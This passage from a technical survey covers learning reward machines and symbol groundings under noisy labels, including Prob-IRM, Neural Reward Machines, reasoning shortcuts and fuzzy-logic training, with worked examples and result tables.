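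The remaining term, k′, is the number of identical traces that Prob-IRM generates from its current machine. Once the policy is good, nearly every episode follows the same successful route, so a rare but genuine trace becomes hard to tell from noise. The generated traces preserve what the machine already encodes, presumably including some of its mistakes. They made learning substantially faster in the hardest continuous task at a noise level of 0.8.

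### Machine size against unexplained examples

ILASP chooses the machine with the lowest score, where

score = length of the machine's rules + penalties of the examples it gets wrong.

A longer machine is worthwhile only if it explains enough additional examples. Parac and colleagues show what can go wrong with a task in which the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. Each transition adds a penalty of 6. The example penalties always total 10 and are divided between the routes according to how often each has occurred. The scores below follow from their figures and use their rounded penalties.

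| Successful episodes so far | Machine accepts A only | Machine accepts B only | Machine accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at A | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 at A, 2 at B | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 at A, 2 at B | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The correct machine accepts both, but it never has the lowest score, so ILASP switches back and forth between two wrong machines. This can happen even without sensor noise. The first few switches take only two or three contrary episodes each, but later ones take more, with seven needed for the tenth machine and about 500 million for the hundredth. Parac and colleagues therefore consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

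The obvious remedy is larger penalties. They total 3,200 by default in the experiments, while each transition counts for 2, plus 1 for each of its conditions. Totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. But with infinite penalties, ILASP would again have to explain every sensor error.

Finite penalties also rule out a common earlier method of keeping machines small, which starts with few states and adds one whenever no machine fits all the examples. With noisy examples, the search can always accept a small machine that doesn't fit some of them, so it would stop too early. Prob-IRM instead allows up to ten states from the start.

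### When to relearn, and what the agent earns

While the agent acts, Prob-IRM maintains a belief over machine states and updates it with Independent Belief Updating, which double counts repeated readings. At the end of each episode, it computes the belief's error as −log p, where p is the probability the belief gave to the true outcome. If a successful episode ends with a probability of 0.9 on "done", the error is 0.11. If that probability is 0.1, the error is 2.3.

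If the average error since the last change exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical p of about 0.55, Prob-IRM runs ILASP again. It waits for a minimum number of episodes between attempts and replaces the machine only if the new one has a better score. Policy training then starts over. With these two safeguards, performance varied little for thresholds between 0 and 2.

This procedure depends on one source of information without noise. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always finds out for certain how an episode ended, for example from a human supervisor. That outcome can correct the machine, but it does not directly pay the policy. The policy's reward at each step is

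(rise in the belief in "done") − (rise in the belief in "failed"),

so a false detection that completes the task on paper earns real reward. Li and colleagues' agents, by contrast, received true rewards throughout. If the policy learns to collect false successes, the only correction is a growing error at the end of its episodes, which triggers another search for a machine.

Because these rewards come late in a task, Prob-IRM uses reward shaping to add smaller ones along the way. Each machine state has a potential, equal to the number of states minus the length of the shortest path to "done". The potential of a belief b, Φ(b), is the average of the states' potentials, weighted by their probabilities. When the belief changes from b to b′, the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards.

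Suppose a four-state coffee machine gives "no coffee" a potential of 2 and "has coffee" a potential of 3. With γ = 0.99, a detection that moves 0.8 of the belief from "no coffee" to "has coffee" gives a shaping bonus of 0.99 × 2.8 − 2, or about 0.77. The hand-written coffee machine in the 2026 paper gives no such bonus because it has a shortcut from "no coffee" to "done" for a cell that contains both coffee and the office. Both early states are therefore one step from the end and have the same potential. In tests on the coffee task, shaping made learning faster but changed the final performance only slightly.

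### Results in two environments

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three OfficeWorld tasks, each with five sets of ten random maps, and on three tasks in WaterWorld. In WaterWorld, the agent steers among twelve moving balls of six colors and must touch certain colors in a given order. The sensors had noise levels of 1.0 (perfect), 0.9 and 0.8. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task that allows coffee and mail in either order, where both of those sensors were noisy.

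The experiments compared Prob-IRM with three other agents. The first had a hand-written machine and the same belief updates. The second used ISA, the method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that Prob-IRM builds on, which treats every label as correct. The third had no machine and used a recurrent neural network for memory.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matches the hand-written machine | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never succeeds consistently |
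| Coffee and mail, then office | Close to the hand-written machine | Good without noise, much worse with it | Fails |
| A, B, C and D in order | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | Good without noise, does not converge with it | Fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | Close to the hand-written machine | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches the hand-written machine | Worse with noise | Learns slowly but succeeds |
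| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at every level | Fails even without noise | No progress |

ISA's failure in the last row is weak evidence of how noise affects it. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their own training setup, which gave ISA all the conflicting traces at once and caused it to time out. The OfficeWorld rows are better evidence because ISA learned well from perfect labels there and got worse when one or two sensors became noisy.

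At a noise level of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, but performance declined at four and dropped sharply at five. If each required detection is correct with probability 0.8, all of them are correct in 51 percent of sampled traces for three locations but only 33 percent for five. ILASP then has too few successful traces with correct labels to learn from. Noise also increased ILASP's share of the running time in the four-location task, from 0.2 percent with perfect sensors to an average of 27 percent at 0.8, with a maximum of 75 percent.

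In a version of the coffee task where all the relevant sensors were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the hand-written machine. False readings could gradually move the hand-written machine's belief to "done" through its shortcut, which ended episodes too early. The learned machine accumulated that belief more slowly. The machine that is correct for perfect labels is therefore not always the best one for noisy labels. The earlier version of Prob-IRM had struggled with more noise in this setting. At a level of 0.5, Parać and colleagues' experiments did not finish within 24 hours, and they considered 0.75 a soft limit for reliable use.

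These artificial sensors have known error rates, so for a more realistic test, Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task. The classifiers' average F1 score, which falls with both missed events and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. With these classifiers, neither Prob-IRM nor the agent given the hand-written machine reached its best performance, but Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the other agent, so most of the loss came from acting on poor labels rather than from learning the machine.

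Even with perfect labels, a learner can infer the wrong task. Suppose the task is to get coffee and then go to the office, but a locked door makes it impossible to reach the office without first getting coffee. Every visit to the office then succeeds, so the smallest machine that fits the traces leaves out coffee. That machine works in this building but encodes the wrong task for one where the door is open. Parac and colleagues suggest adding examples of traces that cannot occur, though generating them without a causal model is difficult.

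### When the uncertainty belongs to the place

In a fixed building, whether a cell has a coffee machine doesn't change, so each visit gives another reading of the same fact. But Prob-IRM converts each reading into a probability separately and carries no information about a cell from one visit to the next.

Earlier work on robot planning had already dealt with both kinds of uncertainty. Ding and colleagues' model uses known probabilities and suits labels that can change from one visit to the next. Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020) planned for environments whose labels are only partly known. According to Parac and colleagues, the sensor model in that 2020 paper is close to Prob-IRM's but changes as new information arrives.

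*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that labels are fixed but unknown, and its agent must infer the reward machine as well. For each cell and proposition, the agent keeps a probability that the proposition is true there and updates it with Bayes' rule after each reading. The table shows these updates for the 95 percent sensor and the prior of 0.02, assuming independent errors, and compares them with Prob-IRM's belief that an agent on that cell has coffee.

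| Readings of one cell | Probability that the cell has coffee | Prob-IRM's belief in "has coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Two detections | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Three detections | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| One detection, then none | 0.02 | 0.28 |

If the errors are independent, Prob-IRM updates too little on repeated detections and does not use a second reading that contradicts the first. If something in the cell triggers the same false alarm every time, the correct value stays at 0.28 in the first three rows, and the map is more overconfident than Prob-IRM.

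Whether another look helps depends on two rates, the chance of a detection when the proposition is true (a) and when it is false (b). After m detections and n readings without one,

odds that it is true = prior odds × (a / b)^m × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))^n

The order of the readings makes no difference. If a and b are equal, both ratios are 1, so the readings never change the odds. Otherwise, readings that occur at the expected rates move the belief toward the truth, even when a is smaller than b. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one if the agent knows its error rates. In an OfficeWorld test by Verginis and colleagues, the agent needed a median of 776,000 training steps to succeed with either sensor.

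The agent labels a cell with every proposition whose probability is at least 0.5, then uses these labels to infer the smallest machine that fits the rewards it has received. The agent keeps receiving readings during training, so it maintains a second, up-to-date map alongside the one it is using. When the two differ by more than a small threshold, it adopts the new map and discards its machine and policy. It also discards all its recorded traces, because their labels came from the old map.

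A wrong map can leave the search for a machine without a solution. In an example from Verginis and colleagues, the agent must bring coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle, and the map wrongly shows an obstacle on a free cell. A route through that cell succeeds with the labels "coffee, obstacle, office", while a route through real obstacles produces the same labels and fails. No machine fits both, and the search may keep trying larger ones. Other mistakes are harmless, such as mistaking water for coffee when the task accepts either.

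Verginis and colleagues used floor plans of real houses to test the effect of correcting the map. The agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. With corrections, it inferred a machine in all 75 plans, and the median run succeeded after 40,000 to 49,000 steps, depending on the sensor model. Without corrections, inference took too long on 12 plans, which they excluded, and the median for the rest was about 190,000 steps. Even a poor sensor was enough, because the map settled after about 500 readings, long before the agent had finished learning its policy.

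In every simulation, the agent's updates used the same error rates that generated the readings. Verginis and colleagues leave incorrect error rates, and labels that change over time, to future work. They prove that the method eventually learns an optimal policy, provided that the map becomes correct and each episode is long enough. For a grid of 108 cells, the required length is more than 10³³ steps. Their episodes in such a grid lasted at most 2,000 steps, so the successful runs are experimental evidence that the theorem does not cover.

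A map also needs places to attach labels to. Parac and colleagues point out that repeated visits are difficult to track in a continuous environment unless someone divides it into cells. In WaterWorld, the propositions are about moving balls, so returning to the same position doesn't give a second reading of the same fact.

### Noisy labels and noisy rewards

Both methods use reliable feedback that doesn't come from the labels. Prob-IRM has the true outcome of each episode, and Verginis and colleagues' agent has the true rewards. Without that feedback, neither method could detect that a machine was wrong.

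Stochastic reward machines deal with the opposite case, where the label is correct but the reward is random. Parac and colleagues credit Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) with a method for learning these machines, and Dohmen and colleagues (2022) with one for machines whose transitions are random. In a stochastic reward machine, the label may correctly show that the agent has brought coffee to the office, while the reward varies from one delivery to the next. The agent's progress is still clear, and averaging the reward over many deliveries gives the value of a delivery. When the label is wrong, the agent's place in the task is uncertain as well.

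Mistaking label noise for reward noise can teach an agent the wrong task. Suppose that in one of every ten episodes labeled only "office", the agent had coffee but the sensor missed it. Those episodes get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A learner that treats the labels as correct and the reward as noisy will estimate that going straight to the office yields 0.1 on average. Going there without coffee always yields 0, and more data of the same kind will only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong estimate.

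## Learning what propositions mean from reward alone

Prob-IRM's agents had a sensor for every event but no description of the task. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies the reverse problem, in which the agent has the complete reward machine for its task but no detector for any of its propositions. For example, the task may be to visit the pickaxe and the gem, but the agent starts with no information about what either looks like. At each step it receives an image and a reward, and it has to learn from the rewards which proposition each image shows.

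The setting is a grid world that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. There are five symbols, one for each item and one for an empty cell, and exactly one is true at each step. In the earlier sections, a label could contain several propositions or none. Here it contains exactly one, so grounding amounts to sorting images into five classes. If propositions could hold together, the machine might need a separate symbol for every combination, or 32 symbols for five propositions. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026), a later account of the same method, points out that real propositions often depend on each other, which means far fewer combinations may be enough.

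### From an image to a predicted reward

A neural network, the grounder, takes the image at step t and outputs a probability pₜ[i] for each symbol i. The reward machine becomes a set of matrices. The matrix Mᵢ for symbol i has a row for each current state, with a 1 in the column of the state that comes next. If qₜ₋₁ is the belief over machine states before the step, the new belief is

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ)

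This is Independent Belief Updating in matrix form. Double counting is less of a problem here, because each image determines its symbol and a well-trained grounder can output probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The reward here depends only on the machine's current state, so the predicted probability of a reward value is the total belief in the states with that value.

The machine for the task "pickaxe, then later gem" has the states "start", "has pickaxe" and "done", each with its own reward. An untrained grounder might give the first image a 0.5 probability of showing the pickaxe, and the second image 0.2 for the pickaxe and 0.4 for the gem. After the first image, the belief is 0.5 in "start" and 0.5 in "has pickaxe". After the second, it is 0.4 in "start", 0.4 in "has pickaxe" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in "done".

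If the agent actually visited the pickaxe and then the gem, it receives the reward for "done" at the second step. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the model assigned to the reward that occurred. For the second step this is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The 0.2 is the probability that the first image shows the pickaxe times the probability that the second shows the gem, so raising either one reduces the loss. Because the calculation uses only additions and multiplications, gradient descent can trace the error back through the machine to the grounder's weights, while the matrices stay fixed.

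### Training the grounder and the policy together

The grounder starts with random weights, so the machine-state belief is meaningless at first. The policy receives the image and this belief and learns with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm. Every 120 episodes, the grounder trains on the recorded images and rewards for up to 100 passes through the data. As the grounder improves, it gives the policy a more accurate record of its progress, which helps the policy get further in the task and produce more informative episodes for the grounder. This dependence can also hold both back, because the grounder gets no evidence about an item that the policy never reaches.

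Rewarding the agent only on completion did not work well. In the task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", a successful episode would show only that the last image contains one of the three items, not which one or what the agent had visited before. Umili and colleagues instead give each machine state a higher reward the closer it is to completion. The machine for this task has eight states, one for each set of items visited so far, but only four reward values, because the reward depends on how many items are left.

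This reward is very informative because it goes up exactly when the agent reaches a new item on the list. In the experiments, the simulator computes it from the true labels. The source of the reward therefore still needs a detector, even though the agent doesn't. Outside a simulator, the method would suit a task where a person can judge the agent's progress but does not want to label thousands of images.

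Umili and colleagues tested eight tasks in two versions of the grid. The agent received its x and y coordinates in the map version and a 64-by-64-pixel color image in the image version. Four tasks required the agent to visit items, in any order or in sequence, and the other four added items to avoid. They compared the method with an agent that had the true labeling function and with a recurrent neural network that learned from rewards without the machine. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with five runs per task.

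The new method came close to the performance of the agent with true labels, and almost matched it in the map version. The recurrent network did much worse and often settled early on a poor strategy, especially when there were items to avoid. Some of this gap is due to the reward machine, which the recurrent network did not have.

In the map version, the grounder receives only a pair of coordinates, so it can learn only which cells hold the pickaxe or the gem, and that grounding fails if the items move.

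The results also measure only reward, so they don't show whether the grounder names each item correctly. An agent can collect the full reward with the names mixed up.

### Groundings that fit every reward

A renaming α maps each symbol to a symbol, for example by swapping "gem" and "pickaxe". It is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one symbol but still gives the correct output for every episode in the data. Some shortcuts exist only because the data is incomplete, and others come from the task itself.

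*LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples using images of handwritten digits. In the first, a network sees two digits and learns from their sum. Many pairs have the same sum, but with enough varied pairs the network is unlikely to learn a wrong assignment of digits to images. A wrong assignment becomes much more likely if the training data never mixes even and odd digits and all the even pairs come first. In the second, the digits are only 0 and 1, and the label is whether they differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gives the right answer for every pair, so the network has an equal chance of learning either assignment, however much data it sees.

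Umili and colleagues call a shortcut "unremovable" if it would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of symbols. A symbol is ungroundable through a formula if some renaming changes that symbol but leaves the formula logically equivalent. Both properties depend only on the task, so one can check them before training.

Both symbols in "eventually pickaxe and eventually gem" are ungroundable because swapping them doesn't change the formula's meaning. Swapping them in "pickaxe, then later gem" reverses the required order. The table shows how many visits the task still needs after each item. This number determines the reward.

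| Task | Route | Visits left, correct grounding | Visits left, swapped grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe and gem in any order | Pickaxe, gem | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| Pickaxe and gem in any order | Gem, pickaxe | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| Pickaxe, then later gem | Pickaxe, gem | 1, then 0 | 2, then 1 |
| Pickaxe, then later gem | Gem, pickaxe | 2, then 1 | 1, then 0 |

The swapped grounding predicts every reward correctly in the first task, so its training loss is as low as the correct grounding's. In the second task, it predicts the wrong reward from the first item onward, and training will correct it.

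The swap does no harm as long as the task stays the same. The swapped agent's machine enters the "has gem" state whenever the agent visits the pickaxe and at no other time, so the policy can learn that this state means "go to the gem next". In general, a renaming that preserves the reward of every possible sequence also preserves what the machine state predicts about later rewards.

### Finding the unremovable shortcuts

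Five symbols have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible renamings, including those that give two symbols the same name. A brute-force search tests each one for logical equivalence with the original formula, which is slow. Umili and colleagues' algorithm compares rewards on sequences of symbols instead. It runs the machine on a sequence and on its renamed version, and discards the renaming if the rewards differ at any step. It starts with one-symbol sequences. A renaming that fails on a short sequence also fails on every longer sequence that starts the same way, so the algorithm can discard most renamings early.

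The algorithm then extends the sequences one symbol at a time for the remaining renamings. Traces can have any length, so it needs a stopping rule. It does not extend a sequence if both versions have reached states that the machine cannot leave, and it does not add a symbol that leaves both versions in the same states. When it has nothing left to extend, the renamings not yet ruled out preserve the reward on every possible sequence. The algorithm took an average of 0.6 seconds for tasks without items to avoid and 0.2 seconds for the others, compared with 400 seconds or more for brute force.

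As described, these rules would not stop the search for some machines. For the specification "whenever a occurs, b must follow", the machine moves back and forth between two states as a and b alternate, so the algorithm would keep extending the sequence. None of the eight tasks has such a loop. Recording which pairs of states the algorithm has already compared would solve the problem, because everything that follows a pair depends only on that pair.

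All eight tasks have unremovable shortcuts. The counts below come from Umili and colleagues and include the correct grounding. The explanations follow from the formulas and account for every count.

| Task, with symbols a to e | Renamings that preserve the reward | Freedom that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 54 | a and b can swap (2 ways); c, d and e can take any of each other's names (27 ways) |
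| Visit a, b and c | 24 | a, b and c in any order (6); d and e (4) |
| a, then later b | 27 | c, d and e (27) |
| a, then later b; also visit c | 4 | d and e (4) |
| Visit a and b; never c | 8 | a and b can swap (2); d and e (4) |
| Visit a and b; never c or d | 8 | a and b can swap (2); c and d (4) |
| a, then later b; never c | 4 | d and e (4) |
| a, then later b; never c or d | 4 | c and d (4) |

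The number of shortcuts is a poor guide to how much harm they can do, although Umili and colleagues take the low counts, out of a possible 3,125, as a sign that the tasks are suitable for learning symbols. The task "a, then later b" has 27 surviving renamings, all of which name a and b correctly. "Visit a, b and c" has only 24, but 20 of them give at least one of the three items the wrong name. If only the reward distinguishes the three items, a randomly initialized grounder that perfectly fits the rewards will name all three correctly in only one run out of six.

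### Reusing a swapped symbol

A shortcut that is harmless in one task can cause failure when engineers reuse the grounder for another. Suppose an agent learned "visit the pickaxe and the gem" with the two symbols swapped, and engineers then use its grounder to compute the rewards for "pickaxe, then later gem". The agent learns to visit the gem first and then the pickaxe, which is the wrong order, but the machine still reaches "done" and gives the full reward every time.

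The task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door" can lead to a more dangerous mistake. Lava is one of the destinations, so the rewards are equally consistent with a grounding that swaps lava and door. Suppose the new specification is "reach the door and never touch lava". The swapped grounder outputs "door" when the agent steps on the lava, so the machine records success, and it records a violation when the agent reaches the door. An agent trained on these rewards will learn to walk into the lava and avoid the door, and a monitor that uses the same grounder will report no violations.

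Ordering the symbols in a formula does not help the grounder learn symbols that the formula leaves out. After training on "pickaxe, then later gem", the grounder may label lava as an empty cell, because no reward depended on the difference. If it does, a rule against lava would have no effect.

If the agent receives true rewards for the new task, the grounder can correct itself by training on them. But in the lava example, the agent has to step on the lava or the door to get that evidence. A few labeled images would be safer. One image labeled "pickaxe" rules out the swap with the gem, and the list of unremovable shortcuts shows which symbols need labels. Another option is to learn a grounding across many formulas, as Pannacci and colleagues do, because a renaming then has to fit all of them.

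### One label for a whole sequence

Neural Reward Machines receive a reward at every step. Other work trains a grounder on recorded image sequences, each with a single yes-or-no label for whether it satisfies an LTLf formula. In an example from *T-ILR* (2025), the images are handwritten digits, and the label is "yes" if every 2 is immediately followed by a 0. Training uses no labels for individual digits. A "no" means that at least one 2 was not immediately followed by a 0, but it doesn't indicate which one.

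Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, continue their earlier work in *T-ILR* and train the grounder without building a state machine. Converting an LTLf formula into a machine can produce a number of states that is double-exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. The machine also has to process the images one after another. Andreoni and colleagues evaluate the formula directly using fuzzy logic, in which truth values can be any number from 0 to 1. The negation of a value x is 1 − x, and there are several ways to define "and" and "or":

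| Semantics | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of x and y | the larger of x and y |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | x + y, or 1 if that is larger |

"Always" joins the values at all steps with "and", and "eventually" joins them with "or". "p until q" has the same value as "q now, or p now and (p until q) from the next step". The result is a degree of satisfaction for the whole sequence. The training loss measures how far this degree is from the yes-or-no label.

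Suppose the grounder assigns "not lava" the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three images. "Always not lava" is then 0.6 under Gödel semantics, 0.43 under Product and 0.3 under Łukasiewicz. If the correct label is "yes", training should raise all three values. Under Gödel semantics, only the third image affects the result, so the other two provide no training signal. Product and Łukasiewicz semantics both use all three images here, but the Łukasiewicz signal vanishes whenever the result is 0. For "always" over ten images, the result is above 0 only if the average value exceeds 0.9. With ten random values, the chance is about 1 in 3.6 million, so an untrained grounder will rarely learn anything from such a formula.

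Product semantics treats the steps as independent events, so small values for "key" in many images add up to a high value for "eventually key", just as false alarms do. It can also give the wrong value when a formula repeats a proposition, since "x or x" comes out as 2x − x² instead of x. Exact probabilistic methods avoid this mistake but need more computation. Lorello and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that fuzzy logic is generally unsuitable for training neural networks.

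Andreoni and colleagues' results support that judgment for two of the three semantics. In their tests, the network received three parallel streams of images, either digits or clothing, in sequences of 2 to 10 steps. The formulas combined one to four rules such as "if A occurs, B must eventually follow", and each rule added two kinds of image to recognize. Each test used 1,000 sequences, and the results are averages over ten runs in each of four settings.

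| Kinds of image | Product: images / sequences correct | Gödel: images / sequences correct | Łukasiewicz: images / sequences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 94.9% / 96.6% |
| 4 | 97.7% / 98.9% | 62.2% / 90.0% | 64.0% / 90.6% |
| 6 | 93.3% / 97.0% | 32.1% / 88.6% | 49.2% / 89.3% |
| 8 | 89.2% / 96.0% | 19.9% / 86.2% | 37.6% / 87.7% |

With eight kinds of image, the Gödel version classified 86 percent of sequences correctly but only 20 percent of images, where guessing would get 12.5 percent. Uneven labels are a more likely explanation for this gap than a reasoning shortcut. A recurrent network without the formula classified 83 to 88 percent of the same sequences correctly, though its image accuracy was near chance. In separate tests with more balanced labels, the Gödel version classified only 50 to 57 percent of sequences correctly. The Product version's high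 image accuracy shows that these formulas largely determine what the symbols mean, so the other two versions failed because training did not find the right grounding.

The Product version was about as accurate as two methods that use state machines, FuzzyA and the exact probabilistic method NeSyA, but much faster. With eight kinds of image, evaluating the formula took 0.05 to 0.07 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for FuzzyA and 5 to 10 for NeSyA. These times exclude building the state machine.

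Another test used fixed sequence lengths from 20 to 200 steps. At 200 steps, with eight kinds of image, the results were:

| Method | Images correct | Sequences correct | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product semantics | 95.6% | 94.7% | 1.6 |
| FuzzyA | 92.2% | 86.3% | 23.8 |
| NeSyA | 95.0% | 92.9% | 32.6 |

Andreoni and colleagues do not yet know why the two other methods lose accuracy on long sequences. Their own data is synthetic, with simple images and labels that are always correct. A wrong label for a whole sequence could be harmful because it would push the grounder toward a different interpretation of every image in that sequence.

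### When the machine is learned too

Dewidar and Umili removed the remaining prior knowledge from Neural Reward Machines. Their model learns the transition and reward matrices, which were previously fixed, together with the grounder by predicting rewards. A temperature setting pushes the matrix entries toward 0 or 1, so the result resembles an ordinary state machine. The designer chooses the number of states, but 5 and 30 gave almost the same rewards. In the same grid worlds, the agent generally did better than one with a recurrent network, most clearly in tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative reward for touching a forbidden item, which shows which step was the mistake.

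When the machine is fixed, a symbol gets its meaning from its place in a formula that a person wrote. "Lava", for example, is the symbol that must never occur. In the fully learned version, the symbols are just five numbered outputs. Swapping outputs 2 and 4, along with their transition matrices, doesn't change the predictions, so each solution has 5! = 120 equivalent numberings. This is true even of tasks such as "pickaxe, then later gem", because the machine can change along with the names, so the order of the visits no longer fixes them.

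The effect appears in the neural networks that Andreoni and colleagues used for comparison. In one of them, a transformer replaced the formula and learned the temporal rule from the sequence labels. With two kinds of image, it classified more than 99 percent of sequences correctly in all four settings, but the image classifier that supplied its input labeled only 66 to 72 percent of the images correctly. The transformer could adapt to whatever code the classifier used, so training did not require output 1 to stand for the digit 1.

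A symbol's only remaining meaning is its effect on the learned machine. A person can look at the images that activate output 3, see that the agent is on the gem in all of them, and name the output "gem". Dewidar and Umili argue that a compact state machine is easier to inspect than a recurrent network, and this naming is an example of such inspection. But the reward doesn't train the model to use separate outputs for items with the same effect. If lava and empty floor never changed the reward, one output may cover both, and an engineer can't use that output to write a rule against lava, whatever it is named.

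## Learning propositions that can be reused in new tasks

A grounder trained on one task can confuse two symbols without losing any reward, but the mistake causes problems when a new formula uses those symbols. Two recent systems train groundings for formulas the agent has never seen, using different kinds of supervision. Pannacci and colleagues train a grounder and a policy together on thousands of LTL formulas, using only task outcomes. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector for each proposition on labeled episodes, then uses those detectors to reward an agent for new tasks.

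### Rewriting the formula as the agent acts

A policy for many tasks needs a record of progress that means the same thing in all of them. Reward machine states lack this shared meaning, because state 3 of one machine is unrelated to state 3 of another. Pannacci and colleagues instead use formula progression, which rewrites the formula after every step so that it covers only what is left to do. The policy then receives a half-finished task as if it were a new, shorter one.

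The rewriting replaces each proposition with "true" if it is in the current label and "false" otherwise. For "until", it uses the same step-by-step expansion as the fuzzy-logic method:

prog(p until q) = prog(q) or (prog(p) and (p until q)).

In the key task from the first section, the rules work as follows.

| Formula before the step | Label | Formula after the step |
|---|---|---|
| (not lava) until (key and ((not lava) until door)) | {} | Unchanged |
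| (not lava) until (key and ((not lava) until door)) | {key} | (not lava) until door |
| (not lava) until door | {door} | True: the task is complete |
| Either formula | {lava} | False: the task has failed |

In the second row, the rule strictly gives "(not lava) until door, or the original formula". Any trace that satisfies the original formula also satisfies "(not lava) until door", so the result simplifies to that formula alone.

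Progression requires a definite label, so the agent uses the grounder's most likely symbol and ignores the grounder's uncertainty, as the Naive agent does at the traffic light. One wrong label can change the formula for the rest of the episode. The risk is smaller here because the agent sees the whole map, so an accurate grounder can get every label right.

A neural network encodes the rewritten formula for the policy. This part of the design comes from LTL2Action, a 2021 method by Vaezipoor and colleagues that assumes the true labeling function is available. Pannacci and colleagues first train the encoder in a toy environment where each action picks a symbol, and then freeze it. Freezing worked best, which they attribute to the stability it provides while the grounder is still unreliable.

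### One grounder for 10,000 formulas

The environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent has satisfied the formula, −1 when the formula has become impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. To train the grounder, Pannacci and colleagues convert each episode's formula into a state machine and predict the rewards from the images, as in Neural Reward Machines. Each formula has its own machine, but all the machines share one grounder, so episodes with different tasks, such as "egg, then door" and "apple, avoiding lava", train the same weights. Converting formulas during training would take too long, so they convert a fixed set of 10,000 in advance.

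Pannacci and colleagues discard most episodes without any reward, because these provide little information. They keep those in which the agent's rewritten formula reached "true" or "false" even though the environment gave no reward. In such an episode, the grounder must have mislabeled at least one image.

Like Neural Reward Machines, the method assumes that exactly one proposition holds at each step. Pannacci and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, because any combination of propositions can become a new symbol. They don't need combined symbols in their environments, where two items never share a cell and zones never overlap. Combined symbols would make the grounding harder to reuse. If "red triangle" were a separate symbol, a grounder trained on red circles and blue triangles would have no examples of it, despite having seen both red objects and triangles.

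### Which ambiguities varied formulas remove

A reasoning shortcut has to fit every training formula, so adding formulas can rule out shortcuts but never create new ones. For example, training on "visit the egg and the door" allows the labeling function to swap the egg and the door, but training on "egg, then later door" does not.

The symbols must also have different roles in the formulas. If "egg" and "apple" appear only in the phrase "egg or apple", the two names remain interchangeable, no matter how many formulas there are.

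The formulas used here should be varied enough to determine the names of all five items, since one single-item task for each item is enough. The random generator that produces the formulas allows such tasks. For example, "eventually egg" gives its reward on the first visit to an egg. A grounder that labels eggs as doors would predict no reward at that step, and one that labels apples as eggs would predict a reward too early.

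The reported results agree with this reasoning. Pannacci and colleagues directly tested whether the grounder had learned the right names by comparing its output with the true labels. In the grid world, the grounder converged within a million steps, or 5 percent of a training run, with accuracy close to 100 percent. It learned faster in tasks with an item to avoid, because touching that item produces an informative reward of −1. But Pannacci and colleagues did not repeat the training with fewer or less varied formulas, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety is necessary.

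### Results on longer formulas

The 7 by 7 grid contains two copies of each item. The layout changes every episode, so the grounder has to learn what items look like rather than where they are. FlatWorld, the second environment, is a continuous plane with colored circular zones. Some tasks consist of one or more sequences of items that the agent can work on in parallel, and others add an item that it must avoid throughout.

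The comparison includes LTL2Action with true labels and a method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), which also learns without labels. Their method trains a small recurrent network for each proposition and each logical operator, then connects them to match the formula's structure. The table shows average returns over five training runs, where 1 means every episode succeeded.

| Test formulas | Pannacci and colleagues | True labels | Kuo and colleagues |
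|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: same kind as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Grid: sequences of 15 items (up to 5 in training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Grid: 12 parallel sequences (up to 4 in training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Grid with an item to avoid: same kind as in training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Grid with an item to avoid: 5 items (up to 3 in training) | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| FlatWorld: same kind as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
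| FlatWorld: 2 parallel sequences (1 in training) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| FlatWorld with a zone to avoid: same kind as in training | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

On the grid, learning the grounding barely reduces performance. The drop to 0.77 on longer avoidance tasks also occurs with true labels, so the policy causes it. The policy is also to blame on the avoidance tasks in FlatWorld, where every method failed even though the grounder was more than 95 percent accurate.

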